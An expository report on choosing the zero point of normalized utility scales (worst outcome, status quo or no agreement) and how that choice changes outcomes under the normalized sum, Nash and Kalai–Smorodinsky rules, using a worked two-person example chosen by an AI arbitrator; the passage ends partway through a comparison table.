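# Where to Put Zero on a Utility Scale: Worst Outcome, Status Quo or No Agreement

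## Utility scales and the three candidates for zero

A utility scale gives each outcome a number, higher for the outcomes a person likes better. When economists and decision theorists use such a scale to describe one person's choices, it makes no difference where zero sits. Zero starts to matter when somebody has to choose on behalf of several people who want different things, as an arbitrator in a contract dispute does, or an AI system that serves many people at once. This requires a rule for combining people's wishes, and many such rules need everyone's utilities on a common scale first. One way to build that scale is to rescale each person's utilities between a low point and a high point, with the low point set to 0. The three candidates for the low point are the worst possible outcome, the current state of affairs, and whatever happens if no agreement is reached.

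The feasible outcomes are everything the decision-maker could bring about. An arbitrator in a wage dispute can set little besides a wage, but a capable AI system can do far more, so its own power determines which outcomes are feasible and how bad the worst one is. In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) also expect trouble when several AI systems act for different people. Such systems will have to bargain on their behalf, at first in commercial negotiations and perhaps later in high-stakes strategic decisions.

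### What a utility number means

Utility here is a number for how much a person prefers an outcome, and the person's choices among gambles determine it. A ranking alone is not enough. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, but Bangkok could be almost as good as Cardiff or barely better than Amsterdam. We can find out by offering the traveller a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and varying the chance of Cardiff until the traveller is indifferent between the two options. If this happens when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4, Bangkok lies three quarters of the way up from Amsterdam to Cardiff. With Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, Bangkok has a utility of 0.75, which is the lottery's average utility, 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1.

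The 0 and the 1 were arbitrary, though. If Amsterdam is 1 and Cardiff is 5, then Bangkok is 4. Each new number is 4u + 1, where u is the old utility, and the new numbers describe exactly the same choices. In general, a person's utilities can be multiplied by any positive number and shifted by any constant, and they will represent that person equally well. Celsius and Fahrenheit likewise have different units and different zeros, and neither is the true scale. Ratios of differences stay the same when the scale changes, so the step from Amsterdam to Bangkok is 3/4 of the step from Amsterdam to Cardiff on every such scale.

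Suppose two travellers with these same preferences have one ticket to Cardiff and one to Bangkok to divide between them. The first traveller's utilities are on the scale from 0 to 1, and the second's are on the scale from 1 to 5. Sending the first to Cardiff and the second to Bangkok gives a total of 1 + 4 = 5, while the reverse gives 0.75 + 5 = 5.75. The total is therefore higher when the second traveller gets the better holiday. If the two scales are swapped, it is higher when the first traveller gets it, even though neither traveller's preferences have changed.

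Two people can have identical utilities on the same numerical scale even when one has far more at stake. One traveller may regard Cardiff as a dream come true and Amsterdam as a living hell, while the other sees every option as somewhere between bad and quite bad. Both can still be indifferent between a sure outcome and a gamble at the same probability, 3/4, and so have the same utilities. We can learn from a person's choices among gambles how outcomes compare for that person, but not how their stakes compare with someone else's.

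Some economists rejected comparisons of utility between people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, Kenneth Arrow held that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning". His impossibility theorem shows that with two or more people and three or more options, no method of combining rankings alone meets five conditions that each look reasonable. Amartya Sen instead took the theorem to show that rankings contain too little information for judging what is best for a group, and argued for using more, including welfare measurements that allow comparison between people. Range normalization falls between these positions, because it uses the strength of each person's preferences, as revealed by gambles, but sets the comparison between people by convention.

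### The normalization formula

The convention needs two reference outcomes for each person. Call the person's utility for the lower anchor a and their utility for the upper anchor b. The normalized utility of an outcome x is then

v(x) = (u(x) − a) / (b − a)

The lower anchor gets 0, the upper anchor gets 1, and every other outcome gets a proportional value. The distance b − a is the person's range. A constant added to all of a person's utilities cancels in both differences, and if they are all multiplied by 4, the 4 cancels in the fraction. The traveller on the scale from 1 to 5 therefore still gets (4 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 3/4 for Bangkok. The formula requires b to be larger than a. If a person is indifferent among all the outcomes, *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (Peitler and Schlag, 2024) sets every value to 0, so that this person does not affect the result.

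Peitler (2024), in *Rational Bargaining*, calls comparisons of absolute utility levels meaningless but accepts comparisons of normalized ones, because each normalized number expresses how well off a person is relative to their own best possible outcome. Normalized numbers do not depend on anyone's choice of units, but the traveller who sees heaven and hell in the list still gets the same normalized utilities as the traveller who sees bad and quite bad, even though the first has more at stake. Normalization stipulates that the distance between the two anchors counts equally for everyone. Where nobody can measure intensity of feeling directly, this can be defended as equal treatment, but only to the extent that the anchors themselves can be defended.

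### Three candidates for the lower anchor

The upper anchor is the person's best feasible outcome unless stated otherwise. The dispute is about the lower one.

The first candidate is the worst feasible outcome. Each person has their own, so two people's zeros will usually stand for different events. Peitler and Schlag arrive at this scale when they loosen Arrow's conditions, and they give a good reason for letting outcomes that nobody intends to choose affect it. In an example they take from Pearce, a planner must choose between x and y for five kindergarten children. Four children prefer x and one prefers y, so x looks better. The planner then learns that the four get 1,001 toys each under x and 1,000 under y, while the fifth has a fatal illness that y cures and x does not. To take the illness into account, the planner has to know how the extra toy compares, for each of the four, with something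 as bad as dying.

The choice of which outcomes to compare can change which option wins. Peitler and Schlag derive two versions of the scale. The first takes the best and worst outcomes from the feasible options, and the second takes them from all possible alternatives, feasible or not. Suppose the only feasible options are x, which gives four children an extra toy but lets a sick child die, and y, which saves the sick child. The first version gives each of the four children a 1 for x and a 0 for y, and the sick child the reverse, so x wins by four to one. The second version also counts conceivable outcomes in which one of the other children dies. The extra toy then makes up only a tiny fraction of each of those children's ranges, and y wins. In this report, "worst feasible outcome" refers to the first version, with the feasible set including everything the decision-maker has the power to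 bring about.

The second candidate is the status quo, the current state of affairs. Everyone's zero is then the same event, though each person has their own utility for it. "Status quo" can mean either the world frozen as it is today or the world continuing along its expected course. For a patient with a worsening illness, the same treatment can count as a loss against the first baseline and a gain against the second.

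The third candidate is the outcome of no agreement. In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) thought it natural to assign zero utility to what each of two bargainers can expect if they do not cooperate. The bargainers' utilities in that case form the disagreement point. Nash considered only bargaining in which neither party can affect the other's well-being without the other's consent. When the parties can do this, each has a reason to make failure look worse for the other, and the disagreement point becomes a threat point.

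The status quo and the disagreement point can differ, although texts on bargaining often treat them as the same thing. They are the same when two people fail to agree on a trade and each goes home with what they brought. But when a wage contract is about to expire, the status quo is the present wage, and the result of no agreement may be a strike, which leaves both the firm and its workers worse off than they are now.

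With the worst feasible outcome at zero, every feasible outcome has a normalized utility between 0 and 1. The status quo and no agreement lie within the range of feasible outcomes, so when either is set to zero, any outcome a person likes less has a negative utility.

### Three rules that use the scale

A scale does not choose anything by itself. Write uᵢ, aᵢ, bᵢ and vᵢ for person i's utility, anchors and normalized utility, with n people in all. Three rules will recur:

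- The normalized sum rule, also called relative utilitarianism, chooses the outcome x with the largest v₁(x) + … + vₙ(x), the total of everyone's normalized utilities.
- The Nash rule chooses the outcome with the largest product of gains over the lower anchor, (u₁(x) − a₁) × … × (uₙ(x) − aₙ), among the outcomes that put nobody below it.
- The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives everyone the same, largest possible fraction of their range, and on a short menu, where equal fractions may not be available, it chooses the outcome with the largest min(v₁(x), …, vₙ(x)).

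The Nash rule needs its restriction because two losses multiply to a positive number. It doesn't use the upper anchor, since dividing each gain by the person's range would scale every product by the same factor and leave the winner unchanged. Nash derived the product from a short list of conditions. No other feasible outcome may be better for both parties, a symmetrical problem must have an equal solution, and removing options that the parties would not have chosen must not change the result. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proved that a different set of four axioms leads to a unique solution different from Nash's. They dropped the condition about removing options, and the normalized sum rule does not satisfy it either. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky and normalized sum rules, an option that nobody chooses can still affect the result, because it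 may be somebody's upper anchor. Nash, Kalai and Smorodinsky all measured gains from the disagreement point, but the formulas work with any of the three lower anchors.

Stastny and colleagues discuss a small game in which the rules lead to different choices. If both players choose the first option, they get 4 and 1; if both choose the second, they get 2 each; otherwise, neither gets anything. Maximising the sum of the payoffs leads to the first option, and maximising the worse-off player's payoff leads to the second. Maximising the product leads to a fair coin toss between the two, which gives average payoffs of 3 and 1.5. Their product is 4.5, compared with 4 for either option alone. Stastny and colleagues worry that developers with different ideas of fairness will train their systems on different rules, and that the systems will then fail to coordinate.

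Those comparisons use the raw payoffs, as if both players' numbers were in the same unit. If we set the failure to match at 0 and each player's best result at 1, the two options become (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1), which have the same sum. The coin toss gives each player 0.75, which is the best result under both of the other rules. Much of the conflict between the sum and the other rules therefore came from the choice of units.

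The coin also shows why it matters whether lotteries are available, as Nash assumed they always are. Peitler's example is an arbitrator who must give one indivisible item to one of two people. Under the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules, the arbitrator should flip a coin, but under the normalized sum the coin flip rates no higher than giving the item to either person. Peitler counts this in favour of the sum, since an arbitrator whose choices among gambles are consistent cannot strictly prefer a toss to both of its possible results. Others think fairness demands an equal chance and is worth some loss of consistency. Peitler answers that the toss appeals largely because people like to see a fair procedure, a coin is an obvious way to break ties, and it keeps a biased arbitrator in check.

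### Ana and Ben

The running example is invented and leaves out lotteries, so each rule has to pick from a fixed list. Ana and Ben are discussing three plans and have asked an AI to choose one for them. The AI could also leave things as they are, let the talks fail, or bring about either of two outcomes that neither Ana nor Ben would ever propose.

| Outcome | Ana's utility | Ben's utility |
|---|---|---|
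| Plan A | 100 | 40 |
| Plan B | 40 | 100 |
| Plan C | 75 | 75 |
| Status quo | 60 | 20 |
| No agreement | 10 | 0 |
| Ana's worst | −900 | −10 |
| Ben's worst | 0 | −20 |

Each column is in that person's own units, so values can be compared only within a column. The −900 describes Ana's attitude to risk. She is indifferent between plan B for certain and a gamble with a 94% chance of plan A and a 6% chance of her worst outcome, since 0.94 × 100 − 0.06 × 900 = 40. Ben is indifferent between plan A for certain and a gamble with a 50% chance of plan B and a 50% chance of his worst outcome. Relative to the plans, Ana's worst outcome is therefore much worse for her than Ben's is for him, but we cannot tell from the numbers whether she would suffer more than he would.

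The upper anchor is 100 for both Ana and Ben. If zero stands for the worst feasible outcome, the lower anchors are −900 for Ana and −20 for Ben. If it stands for the status quo, they are 60 and 20, and if it stands for no agreement, they are 10 and 0. The normalized sum rule picks a different plan in each case.

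## How the position of zero changes each person's influence

The choice of plan changes because moving a person's zero changes how much a unit of their utility counts relative to a unit of someone else's. This happens under all three rules, but in a different way under each.

### The normalized sum

Write out the total of everyone's normalized utilities and split each fraction in two:

v₁(x) + … + vₙ(x) = [u₁(x)/(b₁ − a₁) + … + uₙ(x)/(bₙ − aₙ)] − [a₁/(b₁ − a₁) + … + aₙ/(bₙ − aₙ)]

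The second bracket does not contain x. It is the same number for every outcome, so it cannot affect which outcome wins. What remains is a weighted sum of the original utilities, in which person i has the weight

wᵢ = 1/(bᵢ − aᵢ)

Under this rule, zero matters only because it fixes one end of each person's range, and a person with a longer range gets a smaller weight. An outcome that leaves somebody below zero therefore gets no special penalty.

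For Ana and Ben, only the ratio of the two weights matters. Let r be the number of Ben's units that one of Ana's units is worth, which is Ben's range divided by Ana's. If plan C replaces plan B, Ana gains 35 units and Ben loses 25, so C beats B when 35r > 25, or r > 0.71. If A replaces C, Ana gains 25 units and Ben loses 35, so A beats C when r > 1.4. The rule picks B when r is below 0.71, A when r is above 1.4, and C in between.

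Measured from the worst outcome, Ana's range is 1000 and Ben's is 120, so r = 0.12. Measured from the status quo, the ranges are 40 and 80, so r = 2. Measured from no agreement, they are 90 and 100, so r is about 1.11. Ana's preferences are the same throughout, but moving zero from the worst outcome to the status quo makes one unit of her utility count nearly 17 times as much relative to Ben's.

### The Nash rule

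A person's unit makes no difference to the Nash rule, but their zero does, because the rule subtracts it before it multiplies.

To find the weights, take the logarithm of the product, which has the same winner:

ln(u₁ − a₁) + … + ln(uₙ − aₙ)

The derivative with respect to uᵢ is 1/(uᵢ − aᵢ). This is person i's marginal weight, or how much a small increase in their utility counts at a given outcome. A small change is an improvement if the percentage gains add up to more than the percentage losses, with each person's percentage measured from their own zero.

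Under the Nash rule, a person's marginal weight falls as they gain. With zero at the status quo, Ana has gained 15 units at plan C and Ben has gained 55, so one of her units counts for about 3.7 of his. At plan A, Ana has gained 40 and Ben 20, so one of her units counts for only half of one of Ben's. The normalized sum keeps this ratio fixed at r = 2 and chooses plan A. The Nash rule narrowly chooses C, because moving from C to A multiplies Ana's gain by 2.67 but divides Ben's by 2.75.

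### The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule

Here the lower anchor appears in both the gain and the range, and raising it shrinks both by the same amount. It helps to write the fraction another way:

(uᵢ − aᵢ)/(bᵢ − aᵢ) = 1 − (bᵢ − uᵢ)/(bᵢ − aᵢ)

The shortfall from the person's best outcome, bᵢ − uᵢ, does not depend on the zero, aᵢ. Raising aᵢ shortens the range, bᵢ − aᵢ, so the same shortfall takes up more of it and the person's fraction falls at every outcome except the best one. The person then looks worse off, which is an advantage under this rule because it makes the smallest fraction as large as possible.

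### The example solved

Both Ana and Ben prefer plan A to the status quo, to no agreement and to either of the worst outcomes, so only the three plans can win. The winners are in bold.

| Zero at | Plan | Ana's fraction | Ben's fraction | Sum | Product of gains | Smaller fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst outcome | A | 1 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 60,000 | 0.50 |
| | B | 0.94 | 1 | **1.94** | **112,800** | **0.94** |
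| | C | 0.975 | 0.79 | 1.77 | 92,625 | 0.79 |
| Status quo | A | 1 | 0.25 | **1.25** | 800 | 0.25 |
| | B | −0.50 | 1 | 0.50 | not allowed | −0.50 |
| | C | 0.375 | 0.69 | 1.06 | **825** | **0.375** |
| No agreement | A | 1 | 0.40 | 1.40 | 3,600 | 0.40 |
| | B | 0.33 | 1 | 1.33 | 3,000 | 0.33 |
| | C | 0.72 | 0.75 | **1.47** | **4,875** | **0.72** |

On the worst-outcome scale, every plan gives Ana at least 94% of her range, while Ben gets anywhere from 50% to 100% of his. Ana therefore seems to have almost nothing at stake, and all three rules give Ben his favourite plan. The rules lead to different plans only on the status quo scale.

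### Raising one's own zero

Suppose Ben's zero stays at −20 and Ana's moves up from −900. Each rule starts with plan B, switches to C at some point, and later switches to A:

| Rule | Switches from B to C when Ana's zero passes | Switches from C to A when it passes |
|---|---|---|
| Normalized sum | −68 | 14 |
| Nash | −93 | 32 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | −188 | 50 |

As the zero rises, Ana's utility from the chosen plan goes from 40 to 75 to 100, so a higher zero benefits her under all three rules. The range of zero positions in which the compromise plan wins is narrowest under the normalized sum.

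This result does not depend on the particular numbers. Suppose that, under the normalized sum, x wins at Ana's old weight and y wins at her new, larger weight. Moving from x to y did not raise the total at the old weight, and it does not lower the total at the new one. Everyone else's part of the total is the same in both cases, so the extra weight on Ana favours y or makes no difference, and y cannot be worse for her than x. Under the Nash rule, a higher zero takes the same amount off all of Ana's gains, which shrinks small gains by a larger proportion. With her zero at 10, her gain from plan A is three times her gain from plan B (90 against 30), and with her zero at 30 it is seven times as large (70 against 10).

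Thomson (1987), in *Monotonicity of bargaining solutions with respect to the disagreement point*, found that when one person's disagreement utility rises and everything else stays fixed, the best-known bargaining solutions recommend at least as much for that person as before, though others sometimes gain too. Rachmilevitch (2010), in *A characterization of the Kalai–Smorodinsky bargaining solution by disagreement point monotonicity*, shows that the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution always gives the person strictly more, unless everyone can have their best outcome at once, whereas the Nash solution guarantees only that the person does not lose.

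The difference between the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions appears where the set of possible agreements has a corner, as it would at plan C if lotteries between the plans were allowed. Raising Ana's no-agreement utility from 10 to 12 would then leave the Nash solution at C, where she gets 75, but would raise her utility under Kalai–Smorodinsky from about 76.1 to about 76.3.

The economist Bossert gives the usual reason for wanting this property. A better disagreement payoff increases a person's bargaining power, so it should at least not leave them worse off. That makes sense when zero stands for no agreement, but the property is harder to defend on a worst-outcome scale. Ana's zero is at −900 because an outcome that nobody has proposed would be terrible for her, and this gives her less influence over the three plans.

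The property also rewards lying. If Ana told the AI that her worst outcome was worth −50 to her instead of −900, all three rules would switch from plan B to plan C.

### Scale and floor

With zero at the worst outcome, the normalized sum picks plan B, which leaves Ana at 40, 20 units below her status quo of 60. On the normalized scale, she drops only from 0.96 to 0.94.

No choice of weights guarantees anyone a minimum under the sum rule. A guarantee needs a floor, a separate rule that excludes every outcome that leaves someone below a certain level. If we put the floor at the status quo and keep the worst-outcome scale, B is excluded and C wins with 1.77 against 1.5 for A. If we put the floor at no agreement, B stays in because it gives Ana 40, which is above the 10 she gets with no agreement, and B still wins.

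Some negotiation software already separates the zero point from the lowest utility worth accepting. NegMAS's *Normalization*, which specifies how that program rescales utilities, normally puts a negotiator's worst outcome at 0 and best outcome at 1. It applies the same rescaling to the reserved value, the utility an agreement has to match to be worth accepting. In one example, the utilities run from 10 to 19 and the reserved value is 15. After rescaling, the worst outcome is at 0 and the reserved value is at 5/9.

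The Nash rule excludes any outcome that leaves someone below zero, so what it excludes depends on where zero is. It rules out plan B if zero is the status quo. If zero is the worst outcome, it rules out nothing and selects an outcome that leaves Ana below her status quo, as the sum does. The sum sets no such minimum, and according to *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022), people do not usually count it as a bargaining solution for this reason.

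A floor on acceptable outcomes can also change the scale. For bargaining, Peitler and Schlag first remove every outcome that anyone likes less than disagreement, then normalize over the rest. The disagreement outcome is still included, and no remaining outcome is worse for anyone, so setting zero at the worst remaining outcome is the same as setting it at no agreement.

The upper anchors may move too. Suppose that Ana and Ben would go back to the status quo if they disagreed. The floor removes plan B, Ben's favourite, so his best remaining outcome is plan C, at 75. His range shrinks from 80 to 55, which raises his weight and gives him more influence over the choice between the remaining plans. C now has the highest sum, with 1.375 against 1.364 for A. If we apply the same floor but leave his upper anchor at 100, A has the highest sum. Peitler and Schlag mention earlier versions of the rule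 that keep each person's overall best as the top of the scale, so both procedures have had supporters.

### The case against normalizing first

Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, argues that a group should not fix the weights first and then accept whatever outcome they produce. The paper considers agents with different values in parts of the universe that cannot affect each other. On this view, they could still benefit from a compromise, because an agent that compromises gets evidence that similar agents elsewhere are doing the same. They cannot communicate, so they need a compromise that each would reach independently, and maximizing a sum of normalized utilities is an obvious candidate.

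Treutlein accepts that the agents should all maximize the same weighted sum of utilities. If two agents used different weights, they would trade off the two value systems' utilities at different rates, and both value systems could gain if each agent shifted slightly. When lotteries are available, every efficient outcome (one that cannot be improved for anybody without making somebody else worse off) also maximizes some weighted sum, so a group can choose an outcome directly with a bargaining rule and calculate the weights afterwards. Treutlein prefers this order because weights chosen in advance can leave an agent worse off than with no compromise, and a rational agent would then refuse to take part.

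The example has two agents with two actions each. If both follow their own values, both get 0. Agent 1 can instead take an action that lowers its own utility by 1 and raises agent 2's by 3. Agent 2's other action is worse for both of them. Treutlein normalizes by variance, a measure of how widely an agent's utilities are spread, and the two variances are equal. The sum of their utilities is highest when agent 1 takes the action that helps agent 2, which leaves agent 1 at −1. Range normalization from the worst outcome gives the same result because both agents' utilities have a range of 4, from −4 to 0 for agent 1 and from −1 to 3 for agent 2.

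This example is weaker than it looks because agent 1 already gets the best possible outcome when both agents follow their own values. No compromise could benefit agent 1, whereas elsewhere in the model Treutlein assumes that everyone can gain. The example shows that maximizing the sum can require a pure sacrifice, but not that it can miss a mutually beneficial deal. The case of Ana and Ben is a better example, because plans A and C would both leave each of them better off than the status quo, yet the worst-outcome sum is still highest for B.

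The simplest way to keep the sum and meet the objection is to add a floor, as Peitler and Schlag do. But a floor amounts to a change of weights. To get from B to C on the worst-outcome scale, we would have to raise r from 0.12 to 0.71, so protecting Ana's status quo has the same effect here as multiplying her weight by about six. Anyone who adds a floor therefore concedes that equal ranges did not settle how much her wishes should count.

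Another answer is that not every decision needs everyone's consent. Unlike Treutlein's agents, people who live under a court or a government mostly cannot walk away. If every decision had to leave everyone at least as well off as they are today, whoever benefits most from present arrangements could block any change to them. A defender may also say that people would accept the sum as a long-run policy, before they know which decisions will go against them. Treutlein replies that agents always have some beliefs about how they will fare, and those who expect to lose will still decline. Ana has reason to expect to lose. As long as her −900 outcome remains feasible, it lowers her weight in every decision the AI makes, so her losses need not even out.

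The argument works against a normalized sum without a floor when the parties are free to refuse. It is much weaker if there is a floor or if nobody can leave.

### What equal ranges assume

Range normalization counts everyone's range equally, but the meaning of a range depends on where zero is. If zero is the worst feasible outcome, a person's range is the difference between controlling the decision and having an enemy control it. If zero is the status quo, the comparison is with nothing changing, and if zero is no agreement, it is with the talks failing. Someone could reasonably want to equalize one of these ranges and not the others.

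One argument for equal ranges appeals to impartiality. Imagine an outcome that puts Ana at her upper anchor and Ben at his lower one, and another outcome that does the reverse. If we swap the names and then swap the labels of the outcomes, we are back where we started, so an arbitrator who ignores names and labels has no reason to prefer either outcome. The two weighted totals must then be equal, which requires

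w₁(b₁ − a₁) = w₂(b₂ − a₂)

The weights are therefore inversely proportional to the ranges. A step of this kind is central to Peitler and Schlag's proof. The argument works only if the arbitrator knows nothing else that would favour one outcome over the other. If the arbitrator had independent evidence that Ana would suffer far more at her lower anchor than Ben would at his, the two outcomes would no longer look interchangeable.

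*Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* (Aziz 2019) collects the reasons for normalizing utilities given by computer scientists who study voting and the division of goods. Many of these researchers assume that a person's utilities for all the items add up to 1. If the value of a bundle is the sum of the values of its items, this is range normalization, with getting nothing at 0 and getting everything at 1. Normalization removes arbitrary units, and another main reason for it is that everyone should have an equal say, as when each voter has one vote to spread over the candidates. It also stops people from getting their way by multiplying all their numbers by a thousand. It does not stop Ana from misreporting her worst outcome, though, because that changes her utilities relative to one another instead of multiplying them all by the same number.

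Aziz adds a justification that avoids comparing utilities between people. Suppose a method reaches at least 90% of the largest possible normalized sum. Then no other outcome would still be at least as good for everyone, and better for someone, after a 10% cut in everyone's utility from it. If one were, its sum before the cut would exceed the maximum. The guarantee holds whatever unit each person uses, but it depends on where zero is. Under plan A, a 10% cut takes Ana from 100 to 91 if her zero is at no agreement, but from 100 to 0 if her zero is at her worst outcome.

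Giving everyone's utility the same range can favour people who have less money at stake. Peitler and Schlag consider a seller who either may charge students $20 and adults $35 or must charge everyone $30. They measure each group's gain by its consumer surplus, the amount its members would have been willing to pay beyond what they did pay. With separate prices, students get $10,000 of surplus and adults get $61,250. With the single price, students get $2,500 and adults get $80,000, so the total is larger. Each group's range runs from no surplus to the surplus it would have if the product were sold at cost, which is zero here. The single price takes students from 0.25 of their range to about 0.06 and adults from 0.25 to about 0.33. If there are equally many students and adults, the normalized sum is higher with separate prices. A dollar of surplus for the students counts about six times as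 much as a dollar for the adults, because the students' range is about a sixth as long. This normalization assumes that a good price matters as much to a typical student as to a typical adult, and whether it is fair depends on whether that is true.

Equal ranges do not guarantee equal results. Suppose two people can choose any mixture of two outcomes, one with utilities (1, 0.01) and the other with (0, 1), on scales that already run from 0 to 1. Maximizing the normalized sum picks (1, 0.01), which totals 1.01 and gives the second person almost nothing. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules both pick a point close to (0.5, 0.5). *A metric on solutions of the bargaining problem* (2026) cites some experimental evidence that people prefer results closer to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Aziz notes that maximizing the normalized sum can also leave somebody worse off when there is more to share.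 Extra goods can raise a person's upper anchor, which lengthens that person's range and lowers their weight in the sum.

As *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) points out, Arrow had already noted in 1951 that scaling over all alternatives makes the sum sensitive to adding or deleting options that everyone agrees are worse than some other option. Ana's worst outcome is one of these. If the AI could no longer bring it about, her worst feasible outcome would be Ben's worst, at 0. Her range would shrink from 1000 to 100, and the sum would pick plan C instead of plan B.

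The same paper's own measure of inefficiency calculates each person's range from the efficient outcomes only. For Ana and Ben, these are the three plans. Both ranges are 60, and plan C wins with a score of 1.17, while the other two plans score 1 each. Ana's zero is now plan B and Ben's is plan A, so the −900 has no effect on the result, but the status quo and what happens if the talks fail have no effect either.

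## Zero at the worst feasible outcome

With zero at her worst feasible outcome, Ana's −900 makes up most of her range, so a lot depends on what "worst" means.

### Which worst?

An AI chooses a policy, which is a plan for what to do in each situation it may meet, but the outcome also depends on chance. The worst possible outcome may therefore be far worse than the average result of even the most harmful policy. In *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong puts the low point at the lowest expected utility of any policy, so a catastrophe counts only to the extent that the AI could make it likely. Suppose the policy that is worst for Ana has a 10% chance of leading to her worst outcome and otherwise leaves things as they are. Her expected utility for that policy is 0.1 × (−900) + 0.9 × 60 = −36, so her range shrinks from 1000 to 136. One of her units is now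 worth 0.88 of Ben's instead of 0.12, and plan C replaces plan B as the plan with the highest normalized sum. Plan B would have the highest sum only if some policy had more than about a 13% chance of leading to Ana's worst outcome.

We also have to decide whether to make a new scale for each decision. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, discuss someone who is unsure which moral theory is true and has to put the theories on a common scale, which is formally the same problem as comparing different people's utilities. "Narrow" methods rescale for every decision, and "broad" methods use one scale for all the decisions that might come up.

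Narrow methods can produce cyclic rankings. Suppose three people rank three options X > Y > Z, Y > Z > X and Z > X > Y. When only two options are available, each person's preferred option gets a 1 and the other gets a 0, so summing the normalized scores is equivalent to a majority vote. X then beats Y, Y beats Z, and Z beats X, each by two to one. MacAskill and his co-authors show that every narrow method of the kind they study produces such cycles. They also object that a narrow scale treats every decision as equally important to everyone, although the choice between lying and telling the truth may matter little to a utilitarian and a great deal to a Kantian.

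Their broad version of range normalization uses the average range over all the sets of options the person might face, weighted by each set's probability before the person had learned anything. They accept that hardly anyone could calculate this, because they want a criterion for what is correct and leave open which rule people should try to follow in practice. Ana and Ben's worst-outcome scale covers everything the AI could do, not just the three plans, so it avoids the cycle as long as the AI's powers stay the same.

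So far Ana and Ben have each had their own worst outcome, but a single outcome could be the zero for both. *The Nash Social Welfare Function* (Kaneko and Nakamura, 1979) assumes an "origin", an alternative that is one of the worst states for everyone in society. It lists criteria that a reasonable way of ranking social states should meet and proves that the Nash rule, with zero at the origin, meets them. Unlike a disagreement point, the origin need not be what anyone expects if talks fail.

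Ana and Ben have no origin on their list, since Ben prefers Ana's worst outcome to his own. Two people with exactly opposite preferences can never have a feasible one, because one person's worst outcome is the other's best. An arbitrator could add a disaster that kills everyone, but then the choice of plan can depend on how much each person dreads it. Suppose the disaster is worth −900 to Ana and −1000 to Ben. The product of gains is then 1,048,125 for plan C, 1,040,000 for A and 1,034,000 for B, so the Nash rule picks C, whereas it picked B when Ben's zero was at −20. Both zeros now refer to the same outcome, but Ben has lost his favourite plan because of how he feels about a disaster that none of the plans would cause.

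### The axioms

In *Relative Utilitarianism*, Dhillon and Mertens (1999) observe that we can judge the strength of a preference between two options only by comparing both with others. They therefore drop Arrow's independence condition, which requires society's ranking of two options to depend only on how people rank those two. They prove that exactly one rule, the normalized sum with zero at each person's worst outcome, satisfies weakened versions of Arrow's axioms. The main change, they say, is that society's preferences may now respond to the intensity of people's preferences.

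When people change their minds about a redundant alternative, the replacement condition requires society's ranking of the other alternatives to stay the same. Börgers and Choo (2017), in *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism*, explain that an alternative is redundant if each person finds it exactly as good as some lottery over the others. Plan C is redundant for Ana and Ben, since each can match its 75 with a lottery between their own best and worst outcomes. If Ana's utility for plan C fell to 30, plans A and B would have to keep their order. Her worst outcome isn't redundant, because no lottery over the other outcomes is as bad for her, so the condition allows it to affect how A ranks against B.

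This does not answer Arrow's objection. According to *Quantifying Inefficiency*, he called the rule "extremely unsatisfactory" because options that everyone likes less than some other option can change the result.

The reason these axioms lead to equal weights is less obvious. Börgers and Choo imagine watching a social planner's choices. Suppose the planner could move one percentage point of probability from Ben's worst outcome to his best. The most probability the planner would move from Ana's best outcome to her worst in exchange measures how much Ben counts relative to Ana. Under the normalized sum, this is always one percentage point.

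Börgers and Choo derive this from three axioms and the requirement that the planner respect unanimous preferences. Separability makes the exchange rate between Ana and Ben depend only on their own preferences, so nobody gets extra weight for having unusual tastes. Invariance applies the redundancy condition to the exchange rate. If there are enough alternatives, a series of changes to redundant ones can turn any set of preferences into almost any other. We can even replace a person's best outcome by raising another outcome until it ties with the best. The old best is then redundant, so we can lower it. A person's weight therefore cannot depend on what they prefer. The third axiom, anonymity, requires the planner to treat everyone symmetrically, which makes the weights equal. Dhillon and Mertens replace separability with a weak monotonicity axiom and a continuity axiom. Without continuity,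 a person's weight could depend on how many other people shared their preferences.

The proof does not show that equal weights are fair. Börgers and Choo say they are describing how a planner might choose, and that whether the axioms are plausible moral principles is irrelevant to their purpose. Ana would accept the same gambles whether her worst outcome is horrific or she barely cares which plan wins, and using equal ranges amounts to assuming that she barely cares.

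Peitler and Schlag point out that Dhillon and Mertens assume a social ranking that does not depend on what is currently feasible, so their theorem gives a scale over all possible alternatives. To get a scale over only the feasible ones, we need Peitler and Schlag's own theorem, which lets the ranking depend on what is feasible. They motivate this with an example from Amartya Sen, in which a dinner guest may leave the last apple in the fruit basket but take the same apple when there is a second one. The example works because taking the last apple deprives somebody else. It gives us much less reason to let the choice between plans A and B depend on a disaster that nobody has proposed.

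The redundancy condition has still been influential. *Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism* (2020) extends it to decisions under uncertainty, in which people choose between acts without knowing the state of the world.

### Duplicates, reversals and the colour of the ink

Armstrong defends the same scale by comparing it with four others, in work he did with Cotton-Barratt, Ord and MacAskill. He too is concerned with somebody who is unsure between moral theories. If we simply add up the theories' numbers, a theory that cares about large populations wins even when it is very improbable, so we have to rescale first. Each of the five methods makes a different quantity equal for every theory:

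- Min-max uses the distance from the worst policy to the best.
- Mean-max uses the distance from the average policy to the best.
- Min-mean uses the distance from the worst policy to the average.
- Variance normalization uses the average squared distance from the mean.
- Mean-difference normalization uses the average distance between two policies drawn at random.

All five violate Arrow's independence condition, and under all five it can pay to lie. Armstrong therefore compares them on other properties:

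| Method | Same scale if preferences are reversed | Same scale if an option is duplicated | Same scale if an irrelevant distinction is added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min-max | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mean-max | No | No | Yes |
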